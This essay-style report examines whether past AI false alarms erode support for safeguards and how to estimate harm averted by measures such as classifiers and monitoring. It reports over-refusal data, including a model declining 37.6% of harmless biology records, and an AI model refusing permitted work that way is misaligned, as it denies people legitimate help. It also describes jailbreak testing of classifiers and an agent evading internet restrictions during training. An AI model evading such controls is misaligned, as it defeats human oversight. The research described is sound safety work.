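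These lists are weak evidence about AI. They mostly cover what other people said about other dangers, and a bad record should count mainly against the person who has it. People may also have averted some of the dangers. Governments negotiated limits on nuclear weapons, and plant breeders developed wheat and rice that produced far more food. Mueller himself agrees with a New York Times editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to", which is a reason to consider restraining AI. A list of past predictions of human extinction will contain only failures, however large the risks were, because nobody would be left to list a correct one.

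Mueller also complains that people who warn about AI today have protected themselves from being proved wrong. They give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade, so if everyone survives they can claim to have been "90 percent right". He has a point, since survival would be only weak evidence against the forecast. If an observer thinks the 10% figure is equally likely to be accurate or a hundred times too high, a decade of survival should lower her probability that it was accurate only from 50% to 47%. But this is true of any single forecast of an unlikely event, and does not show that the forecaster is being evasive. A series of forecasts is easier to test. If the same person gave ten separate dangers a 10% chance each and none of them happened, the observer's probability that the forecasts were accurate should fall to 26%.

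David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." He meant the prediction that one company's model would start improving itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become superintelligent. Instead, the leading models performed about equally well and companies kept overtaking each other. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) quoted his post with approval.

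That was fair evidence against the prediction that one company would pull far ahead by 2025. It was much weaker evidence against a takeoff that begins later, once AI can do most of the work of improving AI, and it had no bearing on whether people would use models for hacking. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that Sacks added that the situation could change. The argument continued a year later. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of racing towards AI that improves itself.

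GPT-2 is a fairer comparison than nuclear war because some of the same people are involved. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the GPT-2 paper, now runs Anthropic, where Jack Clark also works. Anyone who remembered GPT-2 had some reason to be suspicious when Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. The blog Moon of Alabama (2026) said the company had "invented another scare story".

If OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 prevented nothing, then under the earlier calculation comparing a careful warner with an alarmist, an observer who began at even odds should put the chance that she is dealing with an alarmist at about 58%. That much suspicion would justify checking Anthropic's evidence more closely, but not ignoring it. Anthropic's evidence was also better than OpenAI's, because OpenAI had imagined how people might misuse GPT-2, whereas Anthropic had already caught a group using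 its models to break into organisations.

### Y2K as a scare and as a success

Many critics use Y2K as shorthand for a false alarm. In *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (2026), the conservative columnist David Strom links to another of his columns, whose title describes AI doom as Y2K, climate change and COVID in one package. Kenneth Smith makes the comparison in the title of *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (November 2026) and writes in the subtitle that the nation needs to modernise, "but safely".

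The comparison with Y2K also appeals to the left. In *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, the progressive commentator Egberto Willies (2026) accepts that the Y2K bug was real but says that fear set off a spending frenzy, and that corporations are now profiting from anxiety about AI in the same way. His account of Y2K is more accurate than the claim that the bug was a hoax.

In *New Initials, Old Issues*, the historian Zachary Loeb (2026) describes Y2K as "a challenge that was successfully met". President Clinton had said in 1998 that if people acted properly, they would look back on Y2K as the first challenge of the new century that they had met. People did act, but many of them now shrug or laugh at it. Loeb says that Y2K cannot settle whether predictions of an AI apocalypse are right. He draws a lesson from it about dependence. Official standards in the early 1970s allowed two-digit years,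 and by the 1990s even people who never used a computer relied on systems that contained the fault. He thinks that AI could become part of banking and telecommunications just as unnoticed.

Loeb is right to stop there, because Y2K is a poor guide to AI. Engineers knew what the fault was and when it would occur, could test for it, and had a repair that worked. None of this is true of the worst dangers people fear from AI. So there is little reason to expect AI safeguards to work just because the Y2K programme did, or to think the AI danger is invented just because some of that programme was wasteful.

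Believing that Y2K was a hoax doesn't necessarily turn people against AI safeguards. The columnist Peggy Noonan, in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It’s Real*, urged people to treat AI "as if this is Y2K, only real". She apparently accepted the dismissive view of Y2K but still wanted more caution about AI.

### Whether the warnings are advertising

Another common accusation is that AI companies issue warnings for their own benefit, though critics disagree about what the benefit is. In *AI alarmism is all too human*, the columnist George Pitcher (2026) argues that frightening stories keep AI in the news and so attract investors. Strom thinks the leading companies want regulation that would turn them into a protected cartel. According to Moon of Alabama, Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to offer Mythos to the public and needed an excuse.

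Prospect's article argues that when a company calls its technology dangerously powerful, it is also praising the people who built it. Journalists then treat those people as the only real experts and push outside critics aside, a complaint the article takes from the linguist Emily Bender.

A good track record would not settle suspicions about a warner's motive. It helps to show whether the warner is usually right, but someone who sells burglar alarms may be right about every burglary in the street and still profit from each warning, and someone with nothing to sell can be wrong every time. Motive matters mainly when others have to take the warner's word, so the best answer to these suspicions is evidence that does not depend on the warner.

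Independent evaluators can provide some of that evidence. If the UK AI Security Institute finds that a model can break into computer systems, the company's motives for saying so first matter much less. But evaluators usually need the company's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and they can measure what a model can do far more easily than they can predict what people would do with it.

A warning is also more believable if the warner has to give something up to issue it. Suppose a warning brings a company publicity worth $50m. If the company only has to put out a press release, an insincere company will do so as readily as a sincere one. If it also has to give up $200m in sales, only a company that believes the warning, or expects to gain in some other way, should go ahead.

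If Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve Mythos Preview to the public, as has been claimed, then it gave up little by withholding the model, and the decision is weak evidence that the company was sincere. But the shortage and the danger could both have been real, and outside tests of the model's hacking ability are useful whatever the company's reasons were.

People who leave their jobs to give a warning are harder to dismiss, because they aren't advertising an employer's product. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers of AI, and Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. Prospect's article objects that the public gives such people too much authority because they helped to build the technology. That objection is reasonable, since someone sincere enough to resign can still be wrong.

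In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on dangerous AI models, and Anthropic gave it only cautious support. This is evidence against the cartel theory, because both companies should have welcomed the bill if the main purpose of their warnings was to get themselves regulated. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, since a company might want a weak national regulator and still oppose a strict state law.

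People who dismiss the danger often have commercial interests too. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) reports that Sankar called the fear of AI a "doomsday cult" with no basis in technical reality. Sankar's company sells AI software, and Sacks is a technology investor. Their interests don't prove them wrong, but anyone who rejects Anthropic's warnings because Anthropic profits from AI should be just as suspicious of reassurance from Palantir.

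### What the polls show

If these accusations had seriously damaged support for safeguards, polls should show people becoming less worried about AI or less willing to regulate it. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, and GPT-2 already had its reputation for hype by then. That share rose to 52% in 2023 and then barely changed, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

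In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. In a September 2026 POLITICO poll, more people favoured pausing the development of more advanced models than opposed it or were undecided, and 63% thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Townhall sided with Trump in its article on his post, but cited that poll and conceded that public opinion "has not yet caught up".

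The three polls asked different questions, so they do not form a single trend. They also can't rule out a small effect. If a third of Americans had heard that OpenAI exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, and this had lowered support for safeguards among them by six percentage points, national support would be only two points lower, which is less than the margin of error of a typical poll. Support might have been even higher without the accusations.

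A better test would be an experiment in which researchers tell a random half of survey respondents about GPT-2 or the unneeded Y2K repairs, then ask all respondents about AI safeguards. Comparing people who think Y2K was a hoax with people who do not would be less useful, because those who already dislike regulation may be more likely to believe it was a hoax. Any difference between the groups could therefore predate their opinions about Y2K.

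Some critics believe the warnings have worked too well. Sacks has blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, according to Eva Roytburg (2025) in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* accuses some AI critics of using fear to push policymakers towards "extreme steps". If these critics are right, warnings have so far increased support for regulation, though that support could fall if people come to feel deceived.

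*Data Center Opposition, Like Fractivism, Is Likely to Fade* quotes the reporter Kevin Killough, who thinks opponents of AI data centres may lose credibility if their dire predictions don't come true, as he says campaigners against fracking did. This had not happened by the 2026 midterm elections. Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, and voters in ten states approved 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres, 17 of which were full or partial bans. But people can object to a data centre because of its noise or electricity use, so these votes are weak evidence about support for AI safety tests.

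General polls may also miss a change in which safeguards people want. Most of these critics accept some precautions. Strom worries about cyberattacks, and the Townhall article on Sankar accepts the need for "practical safeguards" against fraud and deepfakes. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* mocks the fear of killer robots but treats worry about losing a job as reasonable. If the critics' argument spreads, rules against deepfakes could remain popular while precautions against rarer and more extreme dangers lose support. The POLITICO figure of 63% suggests this had not happened by September 2026.

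### The California veto and the fight over state laws

Politicians might turn against safeguards even if voters do not. The most obvious case to examine is California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size and ignored how people would use them. He wrote that smaller models could be just as dangerous and that the law might give the public a false sense of security. He did not argue that earlier warnings had failed, and he agreed with the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also wanted any rules to rest on empirical evidence, which may reflect some doubt about the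 warnings but is also a normal thing to ask of a law about a new danger.

Newsom's veto message contains only the reasons he was willing to publish. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, and he was worried about driving away an industry very important to California. Pressure from companies therefore explains the veto at least as well as weariness with false alarms does.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills on advanced AI, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. SB 53 demands less of developers than SB 1047 would have, which could reflect either weaker concern about catastrophe or a compromise with the companies. Either way, SB 53 gave California its first such law.

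Clark later cited GPT-2 as an argument against licences for AI developers, which is the clearest example of a past alarm weakening someone's support for a safeguard. But he may also have had other reasons to oppose licences, because he doubted that anyone could control the technology for long and such rules could have affected his employer.

The debate over federal *pre-emption*, the use of federal power to override state laws, is a national test of support for AI safeguards. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

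Supporters of pre-emption mainly argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden American companies, especially small ones, and help China catch up. This argument doesn't depend on false alarms, because someone could believe every warning about AI and still think it would be worse for China to build the most powerful systems first.

The timing also suggests that Sacks's post did not cause these policies. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety in January 2025, and the House voted in May, but Sacks did not declare the doom narratives wrong until August. Similar accusations were already circulating and may have had some influence. It seems more likely that officials who opposed regulation for other reasons found the accusation useful.

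Sacks's other arguments fit this explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that he equated demands for more safety measures with deliberately giving up the race for AI dominance. That August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Jeremy Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. They disagreed about whether safety regulation holds an industry back, and that dispute would remain even if both sides agreed on how dangerous AI is.

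Trump called warnings about AI a hoax two months after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which suggests that officials weren't dismissing the danger mainly because nothing bad had happened. Competition with China may be closer to his real reason, since he said in the same post that America is ahead of China and that whoever wins in AI wins overall. But he also promised to be careful and said that law enforcement could rein AI in if necessary.

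Distrust of AI companies may also have weakened support for safeguards, but it can strengthen support too. Strom distrusts the companies and concludes that regulation would mostly protect them from competition. Pitcher also distrusts them and agrees with Trump that the alarm about AI is excessive, but he does not want to leave the technology to the president's "loony billionaire tech-mates".

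## How to show that a safeguard prevented harm

A company that wants credit for preventing harm has to estimate what would have happened without its safeguard. For attempts to misuse an AI system, the basic estimate is

successes averted = attempts × (success rate without the safeguard − success rate with it)

Suppose 2,000 people a year try to use a model for fraud, and 0.5% of them succeed despite the safeguard. If 5% would have succeeded without it, there would have been 100 frauds instead of 10, so the safeguard prevented 90. If only 1% would have succeeded, there would have been 20, so it prevented 10.

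The company sees ten frauds in both cases, but the safeguard stops 90% of the frauds that would otherwise succeed in one case and only half in the other. How far a quiet year should lower anyone's belief in the threat also depends on that share. Once every user has the safeguard, nobody can observe the success rate without it, so investigators have to estimate that rate indirectly.

### Comparing with those who lack the safeguard

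The simplest approach is to compare firms, countries or systems that have the safeguard with similar ones that do not. Suppose 2,000 similar firms have 100 computer break-ins a year in total, and 1,000 of the firms install a new defence. The next year, those 1,000 firms have 10 break-ins and the other 1,000 have 50, so the defence seems to have prevented 40.

Comparing firms with and without a defence works only if the defence doesn't affect the firms without it. Protected firms might share warnings about new attacks, which would help everyone, or attackers might move on to easier targets.

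| Effect on unprotected firms | Break-ins, protected half | Break-ins, unprotected half | Apparently averted | Actually averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Protection spreads to them | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| Attackers move to them | 10 | 80 | 70 | 10 |

Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars, deters thieves from stealing any car in the area because they cannot tell which cars have one. In 1998 the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt estimated that the owners who paid for Lojack received less than a tenth of its benefit. Comparing theft rates between cars with and without the device would miss nearly all of the benefit to other owners. The Y2K comparison between countries had the same weakness, since countries that started late used tools that others had paid for.

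The groups may also have differed from the start. *The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality* (Stokes, Turner and colleagues, 2022) compared the timing and strictness of nine kinds of COVID-19 measure in 130 countries. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 incidence and deaths* (Costa, Rohleder and Bozorgmehr, 2024) used a similar design for 32 European countries. With that many countries, one unusual case matters less. But governments already facing a bad outbreak are more likely to impose strict rules, which can make those rules look ineffective. Stokes and colleagues also point out that people change their behaviour without being ordered to, so people in a country with few rules may still be taking precautions.

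An AI company could compare misuse of its model with misuse of an equally capable one that has no safeguards. But people who intend harm will tend to choose the unprotected model, so it would attract more misuse than the company's own model would have without safeguards. Some of that misuse would come from people the company had turned away.

### Testing with the safeguard on and off

Software safeguards are easier to evaluate than levees or vaccines because a developer can switch them off and run the same test again. Anthropic did this with the classifiers that guard its models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran thousands of automated attempts to get information about chemical weapons from a model. Without classifiers, 86% of the attempts succeeded, compared with fewer than 5% with them. The classifiers also led to the extra refusals and computing power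 use mentioned earlier. The refusal figure, 0.38%, comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals.

The 86% is not an estimate of how often real misuse would succeed, because the researchers had first discarded attempts that failed on a model with no safety training, which almost guaranteed a high rate. They also tested a sample of prompts from people they had paid to attack an earlier version. Those prompts succeeded about 14% of the time without classifiers and 0.5% with them. For 2,000 attempts, the automated test implies that the classifiers averted at least 1,620 successes, while the sample of human prompts implies 270. Both tests show that the classifiers work, but they produce very different estimates of how much misuse the classifiers prevent.

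About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get a safeguarded model to answer ten dangerous questions, with prizes of up to $15,000. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the version they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to sell it. The version that refused less faced only automated tests, so the best evidence of protection and the low refusal rate came from two different systems.

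*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that closed that gap. The version tested refused 0.05% of real traffic and needed 3.5% of the extra computing power that the previous generation required. In about 1,736 hours of work, human testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation.

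The new system saves a very large amount of computing power. The improvement in protection is less certain than it looks, because testers found only one weakness. If the new system were no better than the old one, they would have been expected to find about 3.7 in that many attempts, but would still have had roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The fall in refusals is also smaller than a comparison with the original 0.38% suggests, since the previous-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues used as their baseline refused only 0.073%.

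Everyone who wrote the two papers worked at Anthropic or with it, and paid testers may be less skilled than the best attackers. No one in the prize programme found a method that worked on every question against an intermediate version of the system, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

A low average refusal rate can hide frequent refusals for a small group of users. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs for danger, tested three Claude models on 844 biological records, some of toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6% of the harmless records, the highest share of the three. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of them, but it refused none of the toxins either. If one request in 1,000 came from a biologist with harmless records like these, refusing 37.6% of them would add less than 0.04 percentage points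 to the overall rate. The biologist would probably look for another product, and the company would hardly notice the increase in refusals.

An AI model's own training teaches it to refuse many harmful requests, so a guard program placed in front of it can get credit for refusals that would have happened anyway. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated one guard's refusals from those of the model behind it. Depending on the test set-up, the guard produced none of the refusals, 41–45% of them, or 99%. The 99% came from a set-up that gave the guard information it would not have in real use.

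In one of the more realistic tests, the guard blocked 28 of 100 harmful prompts, and the model refused 34 of the 72 that got through. The figure of 28 probably overstates what the guard added, because the model might have refused some of those prompts anyway. If it would have refused them at the same rate as the others, the guard added only about 15 refusals. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals and did not measure harm. A refused prompt may have come from someone who could never have carried out the plan.

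### Counting blocked misuse

Companies also publish counts and case studies of the misuse they have stopped. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began publishing such reports in February 2024. Google reported in January 2025 that government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini model. Anthropic described in August 2025 how a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.

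These reports are good evidence that people try to misuse AI, which was missing when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. They are much weaker evidence of averted harm, because a count of blocked accounts includes only some of the attempts and doesn't show how many would have succeeded. If a company bans 1,000 people for attempted fraud, it may have averted 50 frauds or 10, depending on whether 5% or 1% would have succeeded. Some of those people will open new accounts or switch to another company's model.

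Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Suppose 5,000 people attempt fraud each year and the company catches 20% of them, or 1,000. If better detection lets it catch 40% the next year, it will report 2,000. Misuse will appear to have doubled, even though the number of attempts has not changed.

Some of the most striking cases involve harm that had already happened, not harm that was averted. Anthropic's extortion case had 17 victims by the time the company described it. The Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026 had already placed invented stories in news outlets. Closing the accounts involved may have prevented more victims and more stories, but the companies could only guess how many.

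The companies choose what to publish, and outsiders cannot check most of it. A high count makes a company look vigilant but its product look dangerous, so companies have reasons to report both high and low numbers. Google's 2025 report was more useful than a bare count because it discussed what the groups had gained. Google found that Gemini helped them work faster but had not given them new abilities. Readers would have some basis for estimating the missing rate if companies reported how far each attempt got before they stopped it and whether the same help was available elsewhere.

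### Learning from near misses

A *near miss* is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but did not. Near misses show how often disaster almost happens, which a record of disasters cannot show when disasters are rare.

Aviation has the best-known system for collecting reports of near misses. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood their clearance and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 the US aviation regulator and NASA set up a confidential reporting system. Pilots send their reports to NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

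Analysts can use near misses to estimate how much harm a safeguard averted. Suppose an AI company's agents get past the first barrier around a test 20 times a year, and a monitoring program catches them 95% of the time. Without the monitoring, 20 agents a year would get out. With it, an average of one does, so the monitoring prevents about 19 escapes a year. One such near miss occurred in September 2026, when an agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions before the company stopped the training run.

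Monitoring deserves credit only for the escapes it stopped. If an agent gets out and happens to do nothing harmful, luck prevented the harm, and the escape is evidence against the safeguard. People often mistake this kind of luck for success. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, foam had struck the orbiter on at least seven earlier launches, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, and NASA treated those launches as successes. Seven safe flights are weak evidence that the strikes were safe, because even if each strike had a 10% chance of destroying the shuttle, there would be a 48% chance that it would survive all seven.

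Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a mission that only luck had saved. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one who failed. In further studies, people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices. The danger felt smaller to them, even if they did not think failure had become less likely.

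*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern appeared in scenarios about evacuating for a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise and drilling for oil in deep water. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people who knew of harmless near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance.

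These were mostly decisions about imaginary situations, and real behaviour may differ. Dillon's *Close encounters* acknowledges Dow and Cutter's finding that a needless hurricane evacuation had little influence on whether people left the next time.

A company that reports a near miss should probably say what failed, what stopped the harm and what would have happened next. It should also decide beforehand what counts as a near miss, so that its staff can't describe every minor fault as a near catastrophe. Georgetown University describes a study which found that even in aviation, useful information from some kinds of near miss goes unrecorded. One example is a Southwest Airlines flight that crashed through a fence at the end of a runway in Burbank in 2000. The pilots had made a steep, fast landing of a kind that had become routine because it had seldom gone visibly wrong.

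### Modelling a world without the precaution

When a precaution covers the whole planet, there is no unprotected group for comparison, so scientists have to simulate one. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals found in old refrigerators and spray cans.

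Newman and colleagues used a computer model that combined ozone chemistry with atmospheric movement and let production of CFCs and similar chemicals keep growing by 3% a year. In the model, two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero by 2058. In northern countries, the summer ultraviolet radiation that burns skin more than doubled by 2060.

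The chemistry is the strongest part of this estimate, because scientists had measured it in laboratories and had watched the same process open the ozone hole over Antarctica. The model leaves out the sea-surface warming that the extra CFCs would have caused and the effect of more ultraviolet light on the lower atmosphere, according to *It's official*, a blog post about the study.

The growth rate is more debatable. At 3% a year, production in 2065 would be about ten times its 1987 level, but at 1% it would be only about twice. The simulation also assumes that nobody would react, but governments and companies would surely have cut CFCs at some point as the ozone disappeared and skin cancer increased. The model therefore shows what would have happened if the world had never acted, which is worse than what would have happened without this particular treaty. It still leaves very little doubt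 that the danger was real, which is what Matt Walsh disputed.

Human behaviour is a much bigger problem in models of epidemics, because people can react within days. In 2020 Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in *Nature* that lockdowns and other measures had averted 3.1 million deaths (range 2.8 to 3.5 million) in 11 European countries by early May. They attributed most of this to lockdowns, which they thought had cut transmission by 81%. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state cited the study in a legal case as evidence that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

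Flaxman's team worked backwards from recorded deaths, which were more reliable than case numbers, to estimate how many people each infected person went on to infect. *A comparative analysis of the effects of containment policies* explains that the team then compared the actual epidemic with a hypothetical one in which the virus kept spreading as readily as it had at the start.

Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, objected that transmission falls even without any measures, because fewer people remain to be infected. This happens in every epidemic, but it cannot explain much of the fall in the spring of 2020. Flaxman's team estimated that no more than about 4% of the population had caught the virus by early May. If each case initially led to four others, 4% immunity would lower that number only to about 3.8.

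The objection about voluntary behaviour is much stronger. People who see full hospitals on the news stay at home whether or not the law requires it. Sweden was one of the 11 countries, and its first wave receded without a general lockdown. If such caution would have prevented half of the 3.1 million deaths anyway, official measures averted about 1.55 million, which is still an enormous benefit. The range of 2.8 to 3.5 million does not cover this possibility because it reflects only uncertainty within the model, not the chance that its main assumption is wrong.

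Most of the measures also began within a few days of each other, and Flaxman and colleagues admitted that they could not separate the effects of measures such as closing schools. Their result is therefore better evidence that the combination of measures and public caution worked than that any one measure was necessary.

### Measuring the missing rate in time

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) built a more formal version of the estimate for AI in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They multiply the number of attempts to cause harm by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage a success would do. They do this for a world without the AI system, one with the system but no safeguards, and one with the system and its safeguards.

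Comparing three worlds separates the harm a model adds from the harm its safeguard prevents, which are easy to confuse. Suppose that 0.4% of the 2,000 fraudsters would succeed without AI, 5% with an unprotected model and 0.5% with a protected one. There would be 8, 100 and 10 frauds respectively. A regulator deciding whether to allow the protected model needs to know that releasing it adds only two frauds. To explain why it pays for the safeguard, the company needs to know that the safeguard prevents 90.

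Clymer and colleagues treat a safeguard as something that slows attackers down. Testers try to get round it, and the developer records how long each dangerous answer takes them, then calculates how many amateurs would still succeed in the time they are willing to spend. This calculation assumes that the safeguard doesn't change the number of attempts, which may be wrong. Suppose 10 of 2,000 attempts at fraud succeed, and 100 would have succeeded without the safeguard, so it seems to have averted 90. If it also discouraged 1,000 people from trying, there would have been 3,000 attempts and 150 frauds without it, so it averted 140. If instead 60 of the 90 people it stopped went on to succeed with another company's AI model, it averted only 30.

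Many of the inputs are expert guesses, and the paper calls this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also warns that choosing the most pessimistic value for every input risks "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason. The figure of 65,000 deaths used in Britain's swine flu planning came from combining pessimistic values in this way.

The best remedy is to measure how often attempts succeed without the safeguard before everyone has it. Two hundred such attempts are usually enough to distinguish a 5% success rate, which would produce about ten successes, from a 1% rate, which would produce about two. For an ordinary harm such as spam, a company could introduce the safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users first and compare the two halves for a month. It would have to watch for people moving between the halves, a problem that also affected the comparison between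 firms.

No responsible company would let people get help with biological weapons in order to test a safeguard. It would have to give volunteers a harmless task that requires similar skills, as the 2025 laboratory trial with novices did, and compare their results with the safeguard on and off. This evidence is weaker because the volunteers are not terrorists making a weapon, but it is far better than no evidence.

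A developer can usually repeat such a test later, because it can keep a copy of the unprotected model, but it cannot go back and observe real users in the months when only some of them had the safeguard. Test results also go out of date as models change. The success rate without the safeguard may rise from 1% with one year's model to 5% with the next. The same safeguard would then avert nine times as much harm, while the public still saw ten frauds a year.

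## How to design precautions that can be defended if nothing happens

Governments have to decide on AI safeguards before anyone knows how dangerous the technology will become. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this the *evidence dilemma*. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

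A government that acts early risks paying for a precaution that turns out to be unneeded. It cannot remove that risk, but it can limit how much an unneeded precaution costs and keep a record that lets others check whether the decision was sensible.

### What waiting costs

Writing on the website Lawfare, legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that governments should usually wait, because lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by delaying too long. They say that the best policy comes from experience, and that regulating a new tool early cuts that experience short. One of their examples is AI companions, chatbots that people use for company.

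This advice is reasonable when harm builds up gradually and a later law can correct it, but much weaker when harm could be sudden and permanent. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to act against the threat of human extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, which they say rules out delay where the consequences could be irreversible.

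Another Lawfare article recommends a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Taken literally, this would favour spending £90bn to prevent a £100bn loss with a one in a million chance of happening. The article avoids that result by limiting the strategy to risks that are more than trivial, but somebody then has to judge how likely the risk is. Both arguments are good reasons to act without a precise probability, but neither helps much in deciding how much to spend.

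A rough calculation can help a government decide whether to act now or wait. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a threat is real, and the government could find out by waiting a year. The precaution costs £1bn and would prevent 80% of a £50bn loss. Waiting saves the £1bn nine times out of ten, or £0.9bn on average. But if a real threat has a 20% chance of striking during that year, waiting also costs an average of 10% × 20% × 80% × £50bn, or £0.8bn. Waiting is therefore slightly better, but acting now is better if the chance of a strike is above 22.5%.

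The example overstates the value of waiting, because a year of research rarely settles such a question. Waiting for the right law is also risky. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush*, the law professor Peter Salib (2025) was puzzled by writers who agree that AI could soon cause large-scale disasters and that targeted laws are needed, yet oppose the targeted bills that legislators propose. A particular bill may be bad, but someone who rejects each one should consider the risk of having no law in the meantime.

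### Orders that can be cancelled

A government that can cancel an order pays the full price only if it needs the goods, whereas with a firm order it pays in full even if the danger never arises. Suppose an order costs 100, cancelling it costs 16, and there is a 20% chance that the government will need the goods. With the option to cancel, the government pays 100 in 20% of cases and 16 in the other 80%, an average of 32.8.

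The right to cancel can also make acting now better than waiting. If the government could start the £1bn precaution now and cancel it a year later for the same 16% fee, an unneeded precaution would cost it £0.16bn instead of £1bn. On average, it would waste £0.144bn by acting now, compared with the £0.8bn it would lose by waiting.

However, suppliers may refuse to include a break clause, as GSK did with Britain in 2009, or charge more for one. If the supplier has to spend 50 on the order before the government decides whether to cancel, it would lose money at the original price, because it would receive only 32.8 on average. It would need to raise the price to about 152 to break even. The government would then pay 50 on average, still half the cost of the firm order, but 152 in an emergency. The government also needs to negotiate early, because a supplier with a queue of customers has little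 reason to accept such terms.

Many AI safeguards are easy to cancel. For example, a company can switch off a classifier in a day. Pausing development may be much harder because of the company's contracts. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* says that Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518bn to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. If that is right, Anthropic would owe about $414bn even if it stopped training new models. It could use some of that computing power for other work, but the contracts would still give it a strong reason not to pause.

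### Triggers stated in advance

A *trigger* is a condition stated in advance, such as a test result, that brings a precaution into force. Until an AI model meets the condition, nobody has to bear the burden of the precaution. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the version that AI companies have adopted. A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky helped develop the idea and has since joined Anthropic.

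In Karnofsky's main example, the dangerous ability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. A company with such a model could release it only if even a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it. The company would also have to store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the company could not do both, it should not release the model or even keep it. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he proposed six abilities that might deserve this treatment.

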